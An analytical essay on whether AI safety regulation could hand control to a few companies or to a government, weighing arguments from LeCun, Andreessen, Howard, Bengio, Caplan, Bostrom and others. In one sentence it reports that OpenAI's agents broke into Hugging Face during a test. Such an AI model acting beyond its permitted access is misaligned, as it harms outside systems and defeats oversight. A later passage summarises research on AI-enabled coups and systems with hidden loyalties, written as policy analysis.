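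*Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Altman responded to the firebombing by asking people to tone down their language about AI. Some experts think the industry's own language is part of the problem. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports their view that people grow desperate when they keep hearing that AI is inevitable and will upend their lives. Executives say this to sell AI, and the gloomiest advocates say something close to it when they put the chance of extinction above 95%. A group like PauseAI at least gives frightened people a way to act, such as marching or writing to a legislator.

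## How safety rules could put a few companies in control

Many critics, especially people who work on open-source software, fear that warnings of AI catastrophe will frighten legislators into writing safety rules that only the largest companies can satisfy. Those companies would then control a technology that everyone else depends on. This could happen even if the people who gave the warnings were honest and right about the danger.

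### Yandle's Baptists and Andreessen's

The usual name for this kind of alliance comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, an article Yandle published in 1983 while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. He had joined a government economic council in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew a good deal, and that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would abolish costly rules.

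Yandle illustrated this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content too, since a rule that closes every bar is easy to administer. Nobody has to lie or conspire. The Baptists get the law they wanted, and Yandle writes that "both parties gain".

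Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied the model to AI, using Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, as his example instead of the Sunday closing laws. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity's existence, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a "cartel" of approved AI companies from start-ups and open source. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, reported the same accusation a month later.

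Andreessen also changed the ending so that the bootleggers win and the Baptists wonder where their reform went wrong. His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers supported because they wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks are now much larger. But this does not show that the law caused their growth, because several of them had already bought failing rivals during the crisis of 2008. Dodd-Frank could also have made the banks safer without making them smaller.

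Yandle's model explains why a rule passes, but not whether it works. A licensing law could enrich Anthropic and also prevent a catastrophe, and someone who thought extinction was 10% likely might accept a cartel to reduce that risk. To show that the advocates' efforts have backfired, a critic needs to argue either that the rule would not make anyone safer or that the cartel would be as dangerous as the AI. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the model "perhaps novel but crude".

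Andreessen stretches the word "bootlegger" as well. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is probably one, and includes AI safety experts and ethicists among people who are "paid to be doomers". These people do have an interest in public concern about AI, but a licensing law would not protect a university researcher from competitors the way it might protect OpenAI. In his margin notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gives for people paid to attack AI. It led to a group of Stanford researchers who had found many benefits in AI and some causes for concern.

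Jacobs also points out that Andreessen makes more money the more AI succeeds. Andreessen's essay ends with his promise that his investment firm will back as many AI engineers as it can. This financial interest makes him a bootlegger for light regulation by his own broad definition.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that same month in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He agreed that regulation is often counterproductive and that a naive attempt to regulate AI would probably do more harm than good. But he thought Andreessen had questioned people's motives instead of answering their main worry, that humans may fail to control models as capable as themselves. Patel's position shows that someone can expect regulatory capture and still think AI is dangerous.

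### LeCun's message of October 2023

Yann LeCun made a similar argument to scientists he knew and respected. On 29 October 2023, a few days before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wrote that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the case for existential risk. LeCun, then at Meta, replied that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were the ones lobbying and were attempting regulatory capture. He wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted a ban on open research, as DailyAI reports.

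A forum thread called *Regulate Us!* reproduces more of the message. In it LeCun predicts that if the "fear-mongering campaigns" succeed, they will lead to what he and Tegmark would both call a catastrophe, because "a small number of companies will control AI". He also counts Stuart Russell among the academics he considers vocal exceptions in a field that mostly supports open research. Two days later LeCun told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business.

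LeCun therefore accused the scientists of being Baptists, not bootleggers. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* quotes him as saying that some of the executives were "genuinely worried" too, but believed they could be trusted with the technology while the public could not. He accepted rules for products such as driving assistance, but opposed rules for research and development, especially limits on how much computing power a developer may use.

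LeCun's employer, Meta, stood to gain from this position. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggests that Meta may have hoped to make its free models a standard and sell other services on top of it, as Google did with its Android phone system. The article adds that LeCun was probably stating his own beliefs, since he could have worked almost anywhere.

Hinton gave two short answers that week. He pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely, which does not fit Andrew Ng's accusation that big technology companies had invented the fear. This did not answer LeCun, who was complaining about the effect of Hinton's warnings. Hinton also suggested sarcastically that people should "open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer". That analogy addresses LeCun's argument, but it works only if open models are about as dangerous as weapons, which LeCun denied.

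In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio accepted that open release might still do more good than harm, because it let academics study the models. But he expected that to change as models improved, and asked who should decide when it had: "CEOs of companies or democratically chosen governments?" Developers cannot repair an open model after release if somebody finds a way to misuse it. He also did not accept that a majority of people with good AIs would defeat a minority with bad ones. An attacker could prepare a biological weapon in secret, and it would spread while the defenders were still looking for a cure.

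Bengio also argued that open weights spread power less than LeCun hoped. The cost of training the best models is growing exponentially, so only a few organisations will be able to train them, whatever the law is. If one of them publishes a model, more people can use it, but that organisation still decides what to build next and whether to publish it. Bengio would make such organisations accept outsiders in their governance and disclose what their models can do. Trusted researchers could inspect the code without being able to take it away.

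LeCun could accept all this and still worry about what legislators would pass. Companies have good reason to support the part of Bengio's plan that restricts open models and to oppose the part that gives outsiders a say in how the companies are run. If they succeed at both, the result will be close to what LeCun predicted. Bengio does take this danger seriously, and his *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) lists concentration of power as one of three catastrophic risks from AI, along with destruction by weak actors and loss of control.

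### Howard's case against licensing

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, considers what would happen if advocates of safety rules were right about the power of AI. Most people who object to such rules think advocates exaggerate it. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded fast.ai, a provider of free AI courses, was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI or Google.

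If progress in AI stalls, Howard thinks, licensing will be an unnecessary nuisance that society can live with. He is more worried about its effects if progress continues. As with a computer or a pen, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm. Regulators who insist on a guarantee must therefore limit the public to a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, instead of the model itself. The company's own staff can still study the full model, retrain it and use it to build the next one, so their lead over everyone else grows.

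Anyone who wants power or money then has a strong reason to steal the model, or to seek a senior position at the company that owns it or the office that regulates it. Howard thinks the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state. He calls licensing "a potent centralization force" and says the board that issued the licences might become the most powerful body in the world. He would rather regulate how people use AI. Users would be liable for the harm they caused, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. Governments would also secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA.

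Howard undermines this argument elsewhere in the essay when he says that limits on training cannot work, because thieves can easily copy a model and volunteers could train one by linking their gaming computers over the internet. If so, the licensed companies would not keep their monopoly for long. He could reply that universities and small companies would obey the law while criminals and foreign governments ignored it. That might be worse than a monopoly, but it is a different danger from permanent rule by a few companies.

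Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. Testing is a kind of use, but a law that covered only finished products would not have applied to the break-in.

In 2023 Howard feared that the European Union's AI Act might effectively ban open-source foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. The final law of 2024 instead excused many open models from some of its paperwork, unless they were powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Neither Europe nor the United States has tried the kind of licensing that worried him most, so nobody knows whether he was right about its effects.

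Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, has since proposed another way to spread power, a research commons with enough resources to compete with the companies. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and he does not want "openness at all costs". But he worries that a few private companies are coming to decide who may work at the frontier. Publishing weights does not meet Bengio's objection about the cost of training, but a commons would if someone paid for it.

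### How a rule drives out small companies

Critics predict that alarm about AI will persuade legislators to require licences or make developers liable for disasters. To comply, a developer would have to hire lawyers, testers and security staff, and much of this would cost the same however many customers it had. A large company could easily afford this, but small ones would leave the market or sell themselves to a larger one, and people who give models away would have no sales to pay for it. The remaining companies would face less competition and have more money to spend on influencing later rules.

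Whether safety rules would put a few companies in control depends heavily on the details. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a law costs every covered company $20 million a year.

| Company's yearly revenue | Share of revenue spent if every developer must comply | Share spent if the law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 100% | None |
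| $100 million | 20% | None |
| Just over $500 million | About 4% | About 4% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Without a threshold, the law would cost the smallest company all of its revenue and the largest a trivial share. A threshold keeps the cost to about 4% of revenue or less for every company the law covers. A critic who predicts that a bill will wipe out start-ups should therefore first check whether it has a threshold.

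A company with a 10% profit margin would lose 40% of its profit when it crossed the threshold, so its owners might prefer to sell to a bigger rival. But $20 million is little compared with the cost of building the best models, and would add only 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. The price of computing power probably keeps out far more competitors than paperwork would.

Licences and liability threaten small companies more than paperwork does. A licensing office can refuse an application or take two years to answer it, which could ruin a new company even if applying were free. A claim for $500 million in damages would bankrupt a small company, but a large one might survive it. Developers of open models are in the worst position, because they could be liable for what strangers do with their models. The critics' argument that safety rules could put a few companies in control is therefore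 plausible for licences and broad liability, but much less so for a law that makes large companies publish their safety plans.

### Who supported the laws

If large AI companies expected safety laws to protect them from competition, they should have supported the laws. Three state bills provide a test.

| Bill | Whom it covers and what it requires | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train: safety plans, audits, a means of shutting the model down, and liability for catastrophic harm | Hinton, Bengio and Musk; Anthropic leaned in favour after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm |
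| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million: published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers | Anthropic and AI safety groups | Technology trade groups; OpenAI sought another way to comply |
| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million: published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | AI safety groups; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | A political committee that Andreessen's firm helped to fund |

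SB 1047 was the strictest of the three, and the companies with the most to gain from a barrier against start-ups mostly opposed it. That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that they were lobbying for such a barrier. LeCun and Ng also opposed the bill, fearing that its liability rules would discourage companies from publishing models. Amendments made this less likely, partly by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer still controlled.

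Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it applied only to the most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. But the limit also protected small companies. Legislators can't avoid this trade-off, because any developer they exempt to preserve competition could build something dangerous without supervision.

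Anthropic comes closest to fitting the theory. It already published safety policies when it endorsed SB 53, so the law required little change from it but made its rivals publish policies too. This gave Anthropic a commercial advantage over other large companies, though not over start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, also complained that an early version of the RAISE Act might harm smaller companies, which one would not expect from a company trying to get rid of them.

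OpenAI's record is less consistent. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, but said the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open source. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 from automatically counting as "high risk" under the AI Act, which would have brought heavier obligations. The European Parliament's draft did not apply that label to them. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be disastrous. That August, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal or European rules.

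A company can capture regulation by weakening rules as well as by tightening them. OpenAI called for a licensing requirement when nobody had drafted one, but opposed or tried to soften several of the rules that legislators wrote. This is good evidence that companies try to shape rules for their own benefit, but poor evidence that they want strict rules to keep others out.

Political donations show the same tendency. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one national policy instead of many state laws. It raised about $125 million that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Brockman has also given $26 million to the pro-Trump committee MAGA Inc., according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*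 (2026). Meta set up its own committees and put $20 million into one in California. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Not all of this money went on advertisements, and some of the donors care about other issues. Still, Leading the Future raised more than six times what Anthropic gave to Public First Action. In Yandle's story the bootleggers quietly benefit from the Baptists' campaign, but most of the large companies and investors in AI have paid to defeat the people campaigning for safety rules.

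### The open-weight letters of 2026

LeCun had accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of wanting to stop open research. In July 2026 a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and the three men had to take a public position. On 24 July, amid talk of a ban, Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared an open letter defending such models.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open models with open-source software, which runs most of the internet and which the US military also uses. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies signed the letter. He quotes its argument that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a small number of them "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers".

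Google and OpenAI signed within days, though both keep their leading models closed and sell access to them. That left Anthropic as the only leading American developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The two signatures count against LeCun's accusation, at least as a description of what Altman and Hassabis wanted by 2026. But the letter did not commit either company to publishing its best models, and signing it put both on the popular side of the argument.

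Amodei replied on 27 July that he had "never advocated" a ban, and denied that he was trying to shield his business from competition, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports. In a statement Anthropic published, he asked for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He was most worried about biology, because someone might use a model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting everybody takes years, even with a crash programme like the one that produced Covid vaccines.

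The leaders of several other companies published proposals that month, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* compares them. The table's last column adds what each company mainly sells.

| Who | What he fears | What he proposes | What his company mainly sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Concentrated control will weaken America | Support for open models | Chips, which open and closed models both need |
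| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | A handful of companies and governments will control the future | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | Advertising |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them | Mandatory tests, and tighter controls on chips and on copying from other models | Access to closed models |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Both dangers, to some extent | Investment in open AI, and a means for governments to slow the most advanced work | Access to closed models |

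Huang, Zuckerberg and Amodei all recommend something that would suit their own companies, so pointing this out does not help anyone choose between them. The choice depends more on whether a powerful model is more useful to attackers or defenders. Huang's case is stronger in computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw can send a repair to millions of machines within days. Nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast, so Amodei's case is stronger in biology. But a general-purpose model may be good at both biology and computer security.

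Amodei's proposal would also favor closed models over open ones, even if it applied the same test to every model. Suppose a closed model and an open one could both help someone make a weapon. The company with the closed model can add filters, watch for suspicious customers and pass the test. The developer of the open model can add the same filters, but users can remove them. The test would then amount to a ban on the most capable open models. The ban may be justified if those models are that dangerous, but Anthropic would still lose some competitors.

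Anthropic's commercial interest is even clearer with distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Amodei wants to stop companies from doing this on an industrial scale, while the open letter defends distillation as normal and widely used. A cheap rival that learned from Claude's answers would take customers from Anthropic whether or not it was dangerous. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* calls Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. It recommends rules based on what a model can do, not simply on whether it is open.

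Hassabis's proposal deserves as much suspicion as Amodei's, though it attracted less. He suggested a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but might later become binding. The companies that pay for it would probably influence its standards, and a newcomer would have to meet standards its competitors had helped write.

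### Seven founders and one share

A few people can also gain control of a powerful AI company without help from regulators. Ordinary shareholders get almost no power under Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, dated 26 October 2026, Fortune reported that month. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold shares in the company. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and the seven founders hold it through a company of their own.

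The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity but can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Zuckerberg, who warns against leaving the future to a handful of companies, likewise controls a majority of the votes at Meta.

Anthropic's founders can defend the arrangement on grounds of safety, because ordinary shareholders who objected to delaying a profitable model for six weeks could not prevent the delay. But those shareholders also could not prevent the founders from abandoning their precautions. The founders face one check, since the trustees could replace most of the board, but the public does not choose the trustees either.

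No safety law created this structure, and rejecting every safety law would not change it. Critics of regulation usually measure concentration by counting companies, but the power of each company's leaders also matters. A law might slightly reduce the number of companies while making it harder for their leaders to hide an accident or punish an employee who reported one. Laws like SB 53 try to prevent such concealment and retaliation, and their revenue threshold limits the damage to competition. Someone who feared rule by a few executives could reasonably support such a law and still oppose licensing.

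## How safety powers could be seized by a government

Advocates of AI safety laws want officials to be able to inspect AI companies and block dangerous models. A later government could use the same powers to punish critics, reward friends or stay in office.

### From a warning to a misused power

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) recounts the history of the atomic bomb, which is a precedent of sorts. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and he later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on it. He and Albert Einstein then warned President Roosevelt, and after some delay the US government set out to build the bomb as fast as it could. Many scientists joined because they feared Nazi Germany would build it first, but they carried on after Germany's defeat. Szilard asked for a demonstration over an unpopulated area, but the government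 bombed two Japanese cities. After the war many of the scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little say.

The charge against AI risk advocates follows a similar path.

| Step | Does anyone have to act in bad faith? |
|---|---|
| Advocates persuade officials that AI could kill everyone | No |
| Officials relax ordinary limits, such as hearings and published evidence | No. Waiting a month for a hearing seems reckless if everyone may die |
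| Legislators let an agency monitor companies or block models | No |
| Other people take control of the agency | No. An election or a retirement is enough |
| They use its powers for other ends | Usually, though some will sincerely mistake their opponents for a danger |

In this argument, the only people acting in bad faith are those who eventually seize the safety powers, and they may never have met the advocates who proposed them. So advocates cannot answer the charge by proving that they are sincere. They have to show that some step between their proposals and the seizure is unlikely to happen, or that the danger from AI is bad enough to justify the risk.

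In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the effective altruist organisation 80,000 Hours accepts that the world may need monitoring and enforcement to stop people misusing powerful technologies, and that totalitarians could capture the institutions responsible for this. It does not think such outcomes particularly likely.

### Caplan on world government

The economist Bryan Caplan set out the argument at length in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He begins with why the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and were secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Their regimes softened only under less committed successors. Caplan thinks this happened mainly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries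 were richer and happier. A regime could avoid this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer country to envy and no rival to fall behind. Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically. He fears that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the reason for creating one, and that it could later turn totalitarian, leaving people nowhere to escape to.

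He gave numerical estimates of the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges in the next 1,000 years and then lasts at least 1,000 more.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
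| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admits that these are guesses. He was worried about a single world government, which by his estimates makes the outcome 250 times as likely as keeping the present number of countries does. His estimates also imply that he gave a single world government no more than a 20% chance over the millennium, because any higher chance would push the total above 5%.

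The estimates are therefore a poor guide to an American licensing office, which would leave every other country in place. They are more relevant to proposals for a worldwide authority over AI. Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that one country might use a breakthrough in a technology such as AI to subdue all the others. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would stop that country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. The release in July 2026 of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model close behind the best American ones, supports him so far.

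Caplan concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action, but he doubts that it often is. He writes that countries that did nothing about poverty in the last century frequently became rich, while countries that waged total war on it frequently starved. But a country whose poverty policy fails can try another, which is impossible after extinction. In a blog post about the book, Caplan wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility of totalitarianism, and that readers who feared for their own future because of the chapter were taking him too seriously.

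### What Bostrom endorsed and what he explored

Bostrom's article appears to support the suspicion that advocates want a police state. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning physics would fail, because somebody would work out how to make the bomb, and a few people in any large population would use it.

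Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

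He then identifies two things that could protect such a world in general: policing good enough to stop almost any individual in advance, and global governance strong enough to bind states. He illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon", where everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and flags suspicious behaviour to officers, who can send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that monitoring the entire population would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

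Bostrom explores this system without recommending that anyone build it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks there is a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that counts in favour but may be outweighed. Its weight depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He also lists considerations against them, including that despots could protect themselves from rebellion and that a captured world government might permanently end political progress. He doesn't say which side is stronger. He suggests one might start with partial measures such as background checks in certain biology laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials and protection for whistleblowers.

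*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks Bostrom's article as a one-size-fits-all plan. A reader replied that Bostrom would agree about the dangers of totalitarianism. The reader is right about the text, but some passages lean towards action. Because a "black ball", a technology that destroys civilization by default, might give only hours or days of warning, Bostrom considers building the surveillance system early and leaving it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on. But he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting anyway. A government that wanted such a system for its own purposes could quote those passages and leave out the rest.

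### Reason's case against two bills

Bills can give people power, unlike philosophers' thought experiments. *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason while California's SB 1047 was before the legislature, examined the bills that groups with ties to effective altruism had drafted.

The more alarming example was the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model federal bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. According to Reason, companies would need a permit before developing many kinds of AI. A presidential appointee at the head of a new agency could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. If the president declared an AI emergency, the agency could seize or destroy equipment and use guards to clear buildings. Selling or even giving away a covered chip without the right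 form would be a crime. The agency would be funded partly by the fines it imposed, which would give it a reason to impose them.

One clause would have made it easy for the agency to tighten its rules but hard to loosen them. The drafters presumably feared that a later government would gut the rules to please the industry. But like any law designed to be hard to reverse, the clause would also have obstructed a later government that wanted to undo an abuse.

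No member of Congress had sponsored the bill, so it shows what one group wanted, not what legislators would accept. Reason's account of SB 1047 is less persuasive. It says developers would have had to prove that their models could never cause critical damage, but also objects that the bill used variations of "reasonable" more than 30 times. A duty to take reasonable precautions is vague, but it does not require developers to prove something impossible. Amendments removed the state division that Reason expected "AI doomers" to run, and Governor Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

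### Thiel's Antichrist and Yudkowsky's treaty

In 2025 Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir and had helped Yudkowsky start the Singularity Summit, gave four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition rules before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him saying the Antichrist will come to power "by talking about Armageddon non-stop". Thiel expects people to accept a single world state in exchange for "peace and safety", a phrase he took from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Greta Thunberg "legionnaires" of the Antichrist who argue for world government to stop science.

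Fortune (2026) explains that Thiel does not think the legionnaires are consciously on the side of anything sinister. His argument is therefore the same as Caplan's, except that it ends with a villain. Thiel also fears stagnation, and *EA as Antichrist*, a neutral summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he sees AI as the only promising technology for avoiding it. Someone who believes that will think a halt to AI is a disaster even if no tyrant exploits it.

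Thiel's description of his opponents is inaccurate in places. Bostrom, for example, said he aimed to make it safe for science and technology to continue. Thiel's own position is also awkward, because Palantir sells surveillance software to governments. The columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that such tools could serve the Antichrist. Thiel grants that the United States is the natural candidate both to build a one-world state and to resist one. If he is right, it matters a good deal what American agencies can already do, with or without Palantir's help.

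Yudkowsky has asked for a ban backed by force, though not for a world government. In Time magazine in March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt, and should be willing to destroy the data centre by airstrike. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

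Reason summarises Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal as a call to bomb rogue data centres and threaten nuclear war against countries that don't stop AI research. The part about bombing is fair, and the strikes could hit countries that had never signed an agreement. The part about nuclear war is overstated, because he asked states to risk nuclear retaliation, not to threaten a nuclear attack, though that is still an extreme request. Someone would also have to decide which data centres were rogue, and a government that wanted a war for other reasons could claim to have found one. On the other hand, a ban that also applied to armies would give a would-be dictator less to seize than one that exempted them.

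### Watching chips instead of people

Advocates reply that regulating AI doesn't require Bostrom's surveillance tags. The bomb Bostrom imagined could be made in a kitchen, but training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could watch those buildings without monitoring anyone else. The FRONTIER Act is one of several federal bills from 2026. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, says it covers "only the handful of companies" at the frontier of AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

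This reply is good for the next few years but weakens as training gets cheaper. If methods become twice as efficient every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $1 million in ten years, and thousands of organisations could then afford it. Inspectors would have to watch all of them, or society would need other defences by then. Yudkowsky's falling cap would mean watching more and more people. A smaller problem exists from the start, because an inspector who can see what a data centre is computing may also be able to see its customers' business.

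Another reply is that leaving AI unregulated does not keep people free. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. In the past, anyone who seized power needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI can do their work, a leader may no longer need them. The paper warns of coups by heads of government, military officials and executives of AI companies. It highlights the dangers of AI systems that obey one person, systems with hidden loyalties, and a single group having far stronger AI than anyone else.

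If they are right, someone who rejects every safety agency in order to prevent tyranny has compared the agency with the wrong alternative. Some of the remedies they propose, such as audits for hidden loyalties and rules about whom a system will obey, require outsiders to have access to the companies. Their argument therefore supports an agency that inspects the strongest models, but it also counts against giving one government office exclusive control of them.

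Some advocates have been relaxed about that distinction. A bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate would have officials draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* calls the bill a big step in the right direction. The bill itself would not nationalise anything, but a president who owned the leading AI company would have the kind of exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

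Legislators can also limit safety powers by law. They can define the danger narrowly, make emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless a court renews them, require officials to publish their evidence, and apply the rules to the government's own models. Bostrom suggests designing a monitoring system so that it works only with the permission of several independent parties. A hostile official who inherited the agency could not then use the system alone. These checks depend on officials obeying courts, though, and a government determined to stay in power might not.

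In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that he feared both uncontrolled AI and the central authority that people might create to control it. He wanted to rely less on anyone's permission, so he proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence and need no central authority to work, such as secure software, protection against pandemics and better ways to check information. These would help against human attackers and weak AI, but it is much less clear that they would stop an AI more capable than all its opponents.

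Buterin seems to have taken that objection seriously. In a January 2025 essay he considered, as a last resort, a "soft pause" that would cut the world's industrial computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies to run, and those bodies could approve only all the chips in the world or none. A government could not turn off a rival's chips while keeping its own running. It could still threaten to turn off everyone's, but it would lose the use of its own chips if it carried out the threat.

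### Weighing extinction against dictatorship

As a made-up example, suppose an agency would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 8% but raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship by half a percentage point. The half point might come from a 10% chance that someone who wants to end democracy gains control of the agency, multiplied by a 5% chance that its powers let that person succeed where they would otherwise have failed.

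If a lasting dictatorship is *d* times as bad as extinction, the agency's net benefit is 2 − 0.5*d*, so the agency is worth having if *d* is less than four. The table shows the net benefit under different estimates.

| Cut in extinction risk | Added risk of dictatorship | Dictatorship is half as bad as extinction | Equally bad | Five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.5 points | +1.75 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
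| 2 points | 2 points | +1 | 0 | −8 |
| 0.2 points | 0.5 points | −0.05 | −0.3 | −2.3 |

A person who thinks the advocates exaggerate the danger tenfold (the bottom row) should reject the agency however bad they think dictatorship is. For a person who accepts the advocates' estimate but expects the agency to fall into bad hands (the middle row), the answer depends entirely on how bad dictatorship is. Most public arguments about such agencies never reach that question, because the two sides disagree about the size of the danger or about who would end up controlling the agency.

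People also have reason to disagree about *d*. Caplan mentions that the Khmer Rouge, the totalitarian regime with the highest death rate, left 75% of Cambodians alive after three years. Someone who mainly counts deaths will therefore put *d* below one. But Caplan himself thinks an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Much depends on how long "lasting" means, since people can recover from a dictatorship that falls after 40 years.

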